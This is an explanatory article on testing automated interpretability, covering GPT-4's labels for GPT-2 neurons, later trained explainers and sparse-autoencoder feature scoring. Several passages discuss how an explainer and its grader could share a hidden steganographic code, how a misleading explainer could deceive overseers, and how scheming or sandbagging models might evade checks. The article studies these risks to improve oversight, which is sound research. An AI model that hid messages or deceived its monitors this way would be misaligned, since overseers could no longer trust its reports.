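# Can humans still check AI-made explanations of AI? How interpretability tools are tested as they grow more complex

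## The concern and the terms needed to test it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained machine learning system arrives at its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The systems studied are mostly neural networks, programs made of many simple numerical units whose settings come from training on data. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not know what mechanisms it has produced, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers.

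Plenty of software needs no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of postal-code sorting, where engineers understand the problem well and mistakes do little harm. Explanations are needed when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong, as is usual with a large language model. Until a few years ago, people both wrote and judged the explanations. Language models now do a growing share of both, and it is no longer obvious that a person could tell a true explanation from a false one.

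### One small network

Suppose a network reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character. It has just received "(1984", so a closing bracket would be a sensible prediction. The network computes its prediction in successive stages, called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one piece of input is an activation, and each unit that contributes a number to the list is a neuron. In this example, the layer of interest has only two neurons, rather than the thousands in a large model's layers, and its activation is (2, 1).

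*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that anyone with the computer can see the neurons, their connections and which ones activate, so reverse engineering seems possible. But someone who sees that the first neuron is at 2 still doesn't know what the 2 means. An obvious first step is to collect texts that raise that neuron's value and look for what they share. In the imaginary network they share nothing, because the neuron rises inside brackets and also inside numbers. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers commonly find single neurons in real networks that respond to several kinds of thing.

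A leading hypothesis about the cause appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Such a direction is a feature. With two neurons, every activation is a point on a plane and a direction is an arrow. Let "inside a bracket" be the arrow (0.6, 0.8), "inside a number" the arrow (0.8, −0.6), and "inside a quotation" the arrow (−1, 0). That makes three concepts on two neurons, and the first neuron takes part in all three. The puzzling activation now comes apart:

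(2, 1) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6)

The network represents "bracket" strongly, "number" more weakly and "quotation" not at all. Some of the arrows overlap, so concepts can interfere with one another, but this works tolerably well as long as few concepts apply at once.

In practice nobody knows the arrows beforehand. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Its middle layer is typically many times larger than the activation, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Write *a* for the activation, *dᵢ* for the direction of feature *i* and *fᵢ* for its strength, which cannot be negative. In a common form, training then adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum small:

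‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term measures how badly the features reproduce the activation. The right-hand term grows as more features switch on, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder loses in exchange for using fewer features. Neither term measures what a feature means, so someone still has to read the texts that switch it on and decide what it stands for, such as "inside a bracket".

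A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Here, one component might mark the opening bracket, another might carry that mark forward to later characters, and a third might raise the probability of ")". Researchers test such an explanation with an intervention, which means changing an activation or a component and observing how the output changes. Subtracting the bracket feature from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains only the "number" feature. If the probability of ")" then drops from 40% to 2%, the bracket feature was helping to produce the prediction. If the probability doesn't change, the feature only accompanies brackets, and the explanation of its role was wrong.

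Sharkey and colleagues divide the procedure into decomposing the network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the procedure starts again. A sparse autoencoder does the decomposing. Describing the parts took hours of human work, and it was the first step that offered a large opportunity for automation.

### Why machines took over, and what can go wrong

Sparse autoencoders for large models can have millions of features. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to label one million, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. *Don’t ask AI to explain itself*, an opinion column in Mint, likewise argues that neuron-by-neuron inspection cannot keep up with the pace at which companies change and redeploy models. Interpretability also has a hoped-for deadline. Dario Amodei, the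 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that it might succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. So researchers turned to an explainer, a model or program that writes explanations of the target model, and often used another model to grade those explanations.

The concern about this arrangement is really several concerns, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious obstacle to human checking is the number of labels. An explainer can produce a million, but a person can read only a few hundred. Reading a random sample gives a decent estimate of the average error rate but very little assurance about any particular label. An auditor may care about only one label, such as the one for a feature that supposedly tracks deception.

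A large language model that writes explanations is also opaque, so a reader who distrusted the target model because nobody understood its workings now depends on a second model with the same problem. If the explainer writes "inside a bracket", the reader cannot tell whether it extracted this from the activation or guessed it from the surrounding text.

A wrong label can also score well. Suppose a label's score depends on how well a judge model can predict, from the label alone, when the feature is active. If the feature responds to brackets, and most brackets in the test texts happen to be in bibliographies, the label "academic references" will score well even though it is wrong. Worse, if the explainer and the program that uses its text are trained together, they may develop a private code in which "dawn" means a bracket within a bracket. The label would then get an excellent score for reasons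 unrelated to the ordinary meaning of its words. Encoding information in text this way is called steganography.

Finally, an explanation may be entirely correct and still be too complex for a reader to follow. Better scoring would not shorten an explanation with ten thousand interacting parts. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that its author often hears the view that faithful explanations necessarily grow more complex as systems do. Even a small network can be hard to understand. In January 2026, researchers described a network with 432 parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) that they had not managed to understand fully, although its only task is to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

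All of this can happen even if the explainer has no tendency to deceive, and a deliberately misleading explainer would make every form of the problem worse.

### Should trust fall as tools become more complex?

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, use a language model to describe activations in prose. They prompted an argument that simpler interpretability tools deserve more trust, because each gain in expressiveness brings new ways to fail. For example, a language model can make up a description of an activation, but a probe can't, because it is a simple formula that only tests the activation for one chosen concept.

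Researchers would ordinarily find such failures by comparing the tool's output with the right answer, but the most important questions have no known answer. Nobody can look up whether a model is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The proposed rule is therefore that trust in a tool should fall roughly in proportion to its complexity. Researchers should prefer a simple method where one suffices, and use complicated ones to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means.

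The argument includes an important concession that trust depends on validation rather than on complexity itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very complex, but biologists trust it because they can compare its predictions with structures determined by experiment. Complexity serves as a proxy for cases where validation isn't possible.

This seems right, but it means the rule applies more narrowly than it first appeared to. Researchers can test even a very complex explainer on questions whose answers they know, for instance by training a model to have a secret and asking the explainer to find it. The dispute is then about whether an explainer that finds planted secrets will also find unplanted ones, and the explainer's complexity is only weak evidence about that.

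A reply to the argument goes further by treating falsifiability, the possibility of showing something to be wrong, as a property of the claim and complexity as a property of the tool. In the supporting example, someone studied a small character-by-character transformer (the type of network behind current language models) by reading its weights directly, which is about as simple a method as exists. One component strongly promoted a quotation mark when it attended to one, and another promoted ")" when it attended to "(". The natural conclusion was that the network had learned the grammar of quotations and brackets.

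Both conclusions were false. A few test sentences showed that in the quotation case, attention went to whatever had followed the same character earlier in the text, a general pattern of repetition. In the bracket case, it went to the most recent bracket, without tracking how many were still open. A simple, legible tool had supported two wrong explanations, and an almost equally simple check exposed them. As their author admitted, the checks were also limited. They only observed attention patterns on handwritten sentences, without any intervention, so the corrected account could also be wrong.

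On this view, a claim is worth considering if and only if it predicts something, whether it comes from an opaque explainer or a tidy reading of the weights. The reply grants that claims about scheming may yield no testable prediction, and that complexity then has to serve as a substitute, so the two positions disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neither addresses the number of claims to be tested. Testing one claim with six sentences takes an afternoon, so if an explainer produces a million claims, people have to choose a few to test.

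### Faithful, plausible, checkable

The false story about bracket grammar was convincing but not true of the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They criticize many papers for conflating the two. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An explanation that looked like nonsense would do less harm, because the judge would ignore it. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe the general danger as unsupported confidence in AI.

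Human intuition is a poor guide here because networks often solve problems in ways that would not occur to a person. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, though nearly anyone would have accepted the explanation that the models recognised scales and fins. They also cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. The faithful explanation was the stranger one in this case, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

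An explanation can also seem plausible when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that signals from parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for how many chances this gave them to find a coincidence. Anyone who searches thousands of a model's neurons for a meaningful pattern runs the same risk.

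Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful reader could not spot an unfaithful explanation. A person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings of quality therefore measure plausibility, however expert the raters. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

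Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model itself. In erasure, one test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes, or delete the unimportant parts and see whether it stays the same. If the explanation can itself make predictions, as a set of rules can, researchers can also count how often it agrees with the model. This comparison assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and the bracket example shows how that can be false. A network that counts open brackets and one that follows the latest bracket will agree on every text without nesting, and differ only on something like "((a)b". Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test, since an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They ask researchers to measure how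 faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and kinds of input, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

An explanation is checkable if a person can test it without trusting the system that produced it. Checkability does not follow from either of the other two properties. The claim "This network counts open brackets" is easy to check, but it is false of the little transformer. "This model suspects that it is being tested" might be true of some activation, yet leave a reader with no independent way to find out. An explanation of doubtful faithfulness can still be useful if it is checkable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where scientists can take a hypothesis from a model's explanation and test it in a physical experiment, without having to trust the explainer.

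### Tests with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim grouped methods of evaluating explanations by how closely the test matches real use, and later work still uses their categories.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, then count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Studies like this are slow and costly, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found them rare in research on language models.

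Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning measures only plausibility. Or they might do what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, in which they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, someone who has read the explanation "counts open brackets" would predict another ")" after "((a)", and this prediction can be checked against the network's output. In a variant, participants also see the output and must say what change to the input would alter it.

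Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead computes a proxy measure. One proxy is the number of features an autoencoder needs per activation, on the theory that shorter lists are easier to read. Erasure scores also need no people, but they provide evidence about an explanation's faithfulness, not its readability.

The doctors' trial is the best test of whether an explanation is useful, but it can mislead as badly as the others about whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

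Few papers on explainable AI report any tests with people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on the subject from the past decade, according to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation, and 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims with empirical tests on people. The researchers had expected 30 to 40%. The count covers explainable AI as a whole, so the rate could differ for papers on the internal workings of language models.

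Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the proxy tracks something people need. They also accepted proxies for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. A judge model's grade is a proxy in this sense, even when the judge performs forward simulation exactly as a human participant would. Researchers still have to measure separately how well people do with the same explanations.

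## GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label describing each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Both models are now obsolete, so the labels' scores are mainly of historical interest. But later researchers built on the procedure, and their methods had the same weakness in how they graded labels.

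### A label, a prediction and a score

According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 then read these excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short label such as "days of the week".

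Another run of GPT-4, called the simulator, then received the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token without seeing the real activations. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, except that a model replaces the human participant and predicts a neuron's activation instead of the target model's output.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Suppose that on five tokens the neuron's real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7, 0 and 2. The averages are 2.8 and 2. Subtracting each average from its own list, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives 5.6 + 2.8 + 26 + 5.6 + 0 = 40. The squared deviations add up to 60.8 for the real activations and 34 for the predictions, so the correlation is

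40 / √(60.8 × 34) ≈ 0.88

The simulator predicted 2 instead of 6 for the last token, but it still scored well because the peak on the third token contributed 26 of the 40. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change the score.

Correlation doesn't reveal whether the simulator's mistakes would matter to GPT-2. For that the researchers had a costlier measure, the ablation score. They ran GPT-2 on a text and recorded the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. Then they ran it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measured how far the probabilities moved. As a comparison, they also fixed the neuron at its average value, which removes whatever information it carried about the text. The score is

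1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

If the predictions shift the output by 0.02 and the average shifts it by 0.08, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the predictions work as well in GPT-2 as the real activations, 0 means that they work no better than the average, and a negative score means that they shift the output more than the average does. Running GPT-2 again for every label takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score.

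Most neurons fire (take a high value) only rarely, so a test on randomly chosen text may contain almost nothing to predict. One remedy was to score each label on a mixture of excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and excerpts chosen at random. This made testing practical but also allowed wrong labels to pass.

### How well GPT-4 did

GPT-4's explanations scored poorly for most neurons, with an average of about 0.15. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of what the neuron did when it was most active. It also said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. How many of the other neurons have a single meaning is still disputed. Scores fell in later layers, and fell steeply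 when the researchers used the method to explain larger models.

Human contractors wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. People also did better than GPT-4 as simulators, which makes a low score hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, the simulator may have failed to apply a correct label, or the neuron may respond to too many different things for any short label to fit.

The researchers found several ways to raise scores. One was to have GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its own label, then revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores also rose, though slowly, with larger explainer models. The biggest gain that Atkinson and Feucht report came from explaining directions in activation space instead of single neurons. The researchers started with a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 label it and adjusting it to fit the label better. In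 layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. This shows that GPT-2 contains directions that are easy to describe, but it gives little evidence of how much of GPT-2's processing they account for, because the procedure selected them for being describable.

The researchers also worried about steganography, since GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator, so they asked people to compare labels. People preferred the higher-scoring ones.

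This is somewhat reassuring, and the risk was fairly small to begin with, because GPT-4 had only followed prompts and had not been trained with rewards for high scores. But a preference for high-scoring labels on average doesn't rule out hidden information in some of them, since a readable label can still contain an odd choice of word that helps the simulator. Paraphrasing the labels and scoring them again would test for this more directly, because a private code would be unlikely to survive rewording, though a label with no hidden information can still be false.

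### High scores for wrong labels

OpenAI released its labels, along with code and tools for browsing the neurons, so outsiders could test them. Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested some of the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that they counted with scores of at least 0.8, so they examined only labels in which GPT-4 was most confident.

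In what they call the observational mode, they read a label as a claim that the neuron fires on all the strings that fit it and on no others. Precision is the share of strings fitting the label on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of strings making the neuron fire that fit the label. Suppose the researchers try 100 strings that fit, and the neuron fires on 40 of them. It also fires on 160 strings that don't fit. Precision is then 40/100, or 40%. The neuron has fired on 200 strings in all, of which 40 fit, so recall is 40/200, or 20%. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

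F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.27

A label this bad could still score above 0.9 in OpenAI's test. If the neuron fires hardest on the 40 strings that fit the label, those strings will fill the top excerpts, and the simulator will predict the peaks correctly. The 60 strings that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, and the 160 other strings that do activate it, lower the score only if they appear in the test excerpts, and any particular string is rare in a large body of text.

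According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". They calculate that if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the error in the label would almost always go unnoticed.

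So the researchers deliberately looked for errors. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and use each in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label. The test again relied on a language model, but the researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

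GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain real information. But on average, more than a third of the strings that matched a neuron's label did not activate it, and half of the strings that did activate it did not match the label. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. That comparison is a little unfair because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

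GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days that did not come after "on". It apparently responded to something about phrases beginning with "on", of which days were the most common example. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "major" and "enormous". The researchers inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the label described. In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to its label.

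OpenAI could object that the standard is too strict, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only to describe neurons at their most active. A label might be correct for strong activations and wrong for weak ones. This would explain much of the poor recall but not the poor precision, which reflects neurons that did not fire at all on strings that fitted their labels.

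A later study, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), traced the problem to the choice of excerpts. Its example is a hypothetical neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall but only 50% precision, because the neuron doesn't fire on half the animals. A good metric should score "pet" above both.

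They turned this into two tests for scores. Starting from a correct record of which inputs fit a label, they either erased half of the entries at random, as if the label were too narrow, or added extra ones, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of 18 scores in use or proposed, only five passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when it was computed on a mixture of top and random excerpts, as in 2023. The problem was therefore the sample, which contained too few of the cases where a label goes wrong, rather than the formula.

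Replacing the simulator with people would not fix this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most studies with human raters check only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures recall alone. A rater who sees only the dogs and the cat will agree that "animal" fits. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes using a model to choose the most informative inputs for people to rate, so that they spend their limited time on inputs more likely to reveal a wrong label.

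### Swapping one activation for another

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only what a neuron responds to. OpenAI acknowledged this, giving the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might prepare GPT-2 to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either way.

Huang and colleagues' interventional mode tests whether GPT-2 uses the information a neuron's label describes. Given "The year after 2023 is", a capable model continues with 2024. The researchers run the model on this text but replace one neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron may respond to years, but this task doesn't depend on it.

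Many neurons have similar labels, so the researchers worked with groups. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. They then wrote tasks that GPT-2 XL solved perfectly, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, swapped the activations of the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as expected. For comparison, they swapped neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by measuring which were active on the concept's words and inactive on others.

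On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did better than random, but still much worse than those chosen by direct measurement. Suitable neurons did exist, since direct measurement found them, but the labels failed to identify them. The labels would therefore be little help to someone deciding which part of GPT-2 to edit.

A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the neuron might matter in some task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues admit this but think each failure should lower confidence in the label. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely correlated with a concept could account for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. They concluded that individual neurons were probably the wrong thing to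 label.

Huang and colleagues also had doubts about writing explanations in ordinary language. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this predicts that the neuron will fire on a question mark. Testing a label requires first deciding what it predicts, and two careful people might decide differently. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would make their meaning clear, though fewer people could read them.

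### Explainers trained for the job

GPT-4 had no special training in writing labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models to do this. They work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 neurons of the kind they labelled.

Their explainer wrote many candidate labels for each neuron, and a simulator picked the best. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. The researchers trained the simulator to predict activations from the explainer's labels, then trained a new explainer on the labels that the simulator had ranked highest. The whole job cost about $0.046 per neuron, or some $21,000 in total. *Automatically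 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced other ways to make scoring cheaper.

This time the explainer's labels beat a human expert's, averaging 0.61 on new text against 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, who had earlier written the best labels among four experts, labelled 100 neurons in six hours. The expert could revise the labels after seeing the simulator's scores, but tried only about three per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. Some of the explainer's lead may therefore come from its extra attempts.

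Mutual training also makes steganography a more serious possibility than it was in 2023, because the simulator learned from the explainer's writing and the explainer was then trained to write labels that scored well with the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator may have picked up patterns that people can't interpret, and may favour labels that are harder for people to understand. They also scored the same labels with a larger Llama model that wasn't trained for the task. The explainer's labels still scored higher, by 0.38 to 0.34, and were better for 65 neurons out of 100, compared with 75 under the trained simulator. A private code between the explainer and its simulator is therefore unlikely to account for the whole lead.

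But the check also shows how much a score depends on the simulator. The same labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another. Comparing either figure with the 0.15 from 2023 therefore doesn't show that labels became several times more accurate, particularly since the target model and the texts had also changed.

The sampling problem also remained. Choi and colleagues tested each label on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, so a label could be far too broad and still score well. When they used the labels in practice, they found neurons labeled "bible" that were active on text with no biblical content. They concluded that applications such as steering a model would need more precise labels and a score that measures precision.

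*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes explainers that can label a feature without reading excerpts. The explainer takes the feature's direction as input and learns to produce the label that an automatic procedure has already written for it. Other explainers in the paper learned to predict the results of interventions, such as which parts of the target model or its input affect the output. The paper also reports evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Predictions about interventions are easier to check than labels, because anyone with access to the target model can run the intervention and compare the result with the prediction. An explainer that learned from automatic labels may have learned their mistakes, and comparing its output with more labels of the same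 kind would not expose them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly defend the use of neurons to explain models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, they traced a circuit of about 100 neurons. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' failure to change GPT-2's behaviour through any one neuron, since the neurons in the circuit work as a group. It also makes human checking more realistic for a particular behaviour, because a person could write a few dozen sentences for each of 100 neurons to see whether the labels hold, which nobody could do by hand for all 458,752 labels.

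## Automatic labels for millions of features, and the control with untrained networks

Huang and colleagues suspected that single neurons are the wrong thing to label. Sparse autoencoder features are an obvious alternative, but there are far more of them. Google's language model Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and there are autoencoders with 131,000 features for each layer, or about 5.5 million features in total. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, describes free software that labels features at this scale and then grades the labels. Another group later used the same approach on untrained networks, and the labels scored about as well as those for trained networks.

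### Writing the labels

The software runs the target model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. Even this is too little text for some features. On average, 15% of the 131,000 features in a layer of Gemma never fired, and about another 15% fired no more than 200 times. This was partly due to the choice of text, since only 1% never fired on text closer to the autoencoders' training data. But a feature without examples can't be labeled, and the concepts an auditor most wants to find may well be rare.

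The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short label for the feature. Excerpts this short work for most features, but Paulo and colleagues expect them to fail for features that track something over a long passage.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Llama was given only the strongest activations of one Gemma feature, as GPT-4 had been in 2023, it produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of strengths, it added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy. This broader label scored 0.93 instead of 0.74 on a test of whether it predicts where the feature is active. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. From the strongest examples, Llama correctly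 linked the feature to food and leftovers, but from the mixed ones it produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored little better than guessing. On average, the wider sample helped slightly.

The researchers estimate that writing a million labels this way costs $200. Their figures imply that grading them with one of the cheaper scores costs about $5,900, so checking labels now costs more than writing them, even when machines do the checking.

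### Five scores

Simulation, the 2023 method in which a judge model predicts an activation for every token, costs several times more still. Paulo and colleagues also think it measures the wrong thing. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what there is to know about it is whether a given text activates it. They therefore treat a label as a classifier, a rule for sorting texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

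In detection, a judge model receives the label and five excerpts at a time, and predicts whether each excerpt activates the feature. The test uses 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. The activating excerpts come in equal numbers from ten levels of activation strength, so a label that fits only the strongest scores lower.

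Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the label is about the tight end position in American football, a mark on "tight end" is correct and a mark on "about" is wrong. A label that names the right words but the wrong kind of context can score well in fuzzing and poorly in detection.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The model computes how probable an excerpt is after the real label and after the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". If the real label makes the excerpt eight times as probable, the excerpt's value is log 8, or about 2.1. The label's score is the chance that a randomly chosen active excerpt has a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. This measure, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless label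 and 1 for a perfect one.

Embedding scoring takes the least compute. A small model turns the label and each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the software measures how similar the label's list is to each excerpt's. The score is again an AUROC.

These four scores all measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but half of their test excerpts contain the feature, whereas most features are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Suppose a judge using a label accepts 95% of active excerpts and wrongly accepts 5% of inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.95. Among 100,000 ordinary excerpts, 100 of them active, it would accept 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. Fewer than 2% of the excerpts it accepted would activate the feature. Huang and colleagues had found this lack of precision in GPT-4's labels, and a balanced test understates it. The inactive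 excerpts are also random, so they seldom include near misses. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder ones from texts that activate similar features, and note earlier findings that many labels can't tell such features apart.

Intervention scoring is the only one of the five that tests what a feature does. In layer 32 of Gemma, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple property in common, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 in detection. For such features, the explainer sees which next tokens become more probable when the researchers amplify the feature, and writes a label for the effect. The target model then continues some new prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the amplification. A scoring model reads each continuation and computes the probability of the label as a description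 of what the text has too much of:

S = average of [log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Amplifying a feature strongly enough can make the model give much the same output whatever the prompt, and that output would be easy to label. The researchers therefore compared interventions that changed the output by equal amounts.

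On average, features with low fuzzing scores had effects that were slightly easier to describe. Some features that look meaningless in the usual tests may therefore have a clear role in the output. But amplification shows a feature's effect at a strength the researchers chose, and the feature may matter less at its ordinary strength.

### Where the scores disagree

The researchers compared how each score ranked 800 labels. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the labels in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. They also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well each of 81 labels described what was active in particular texts.

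| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not reported |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |

Disagreements between the scores can be informative. One Gemma feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 in fuzzing, because the judge could see that a marked "is" fitted. It scored 0.43 in detection, worse than guessing, because almost any sentence contains a verb like that. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the judge had to say which part of each address was active. Anyone who saw only the higher score would have trusted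 either label too much, and the researchers recommend using more than one score.

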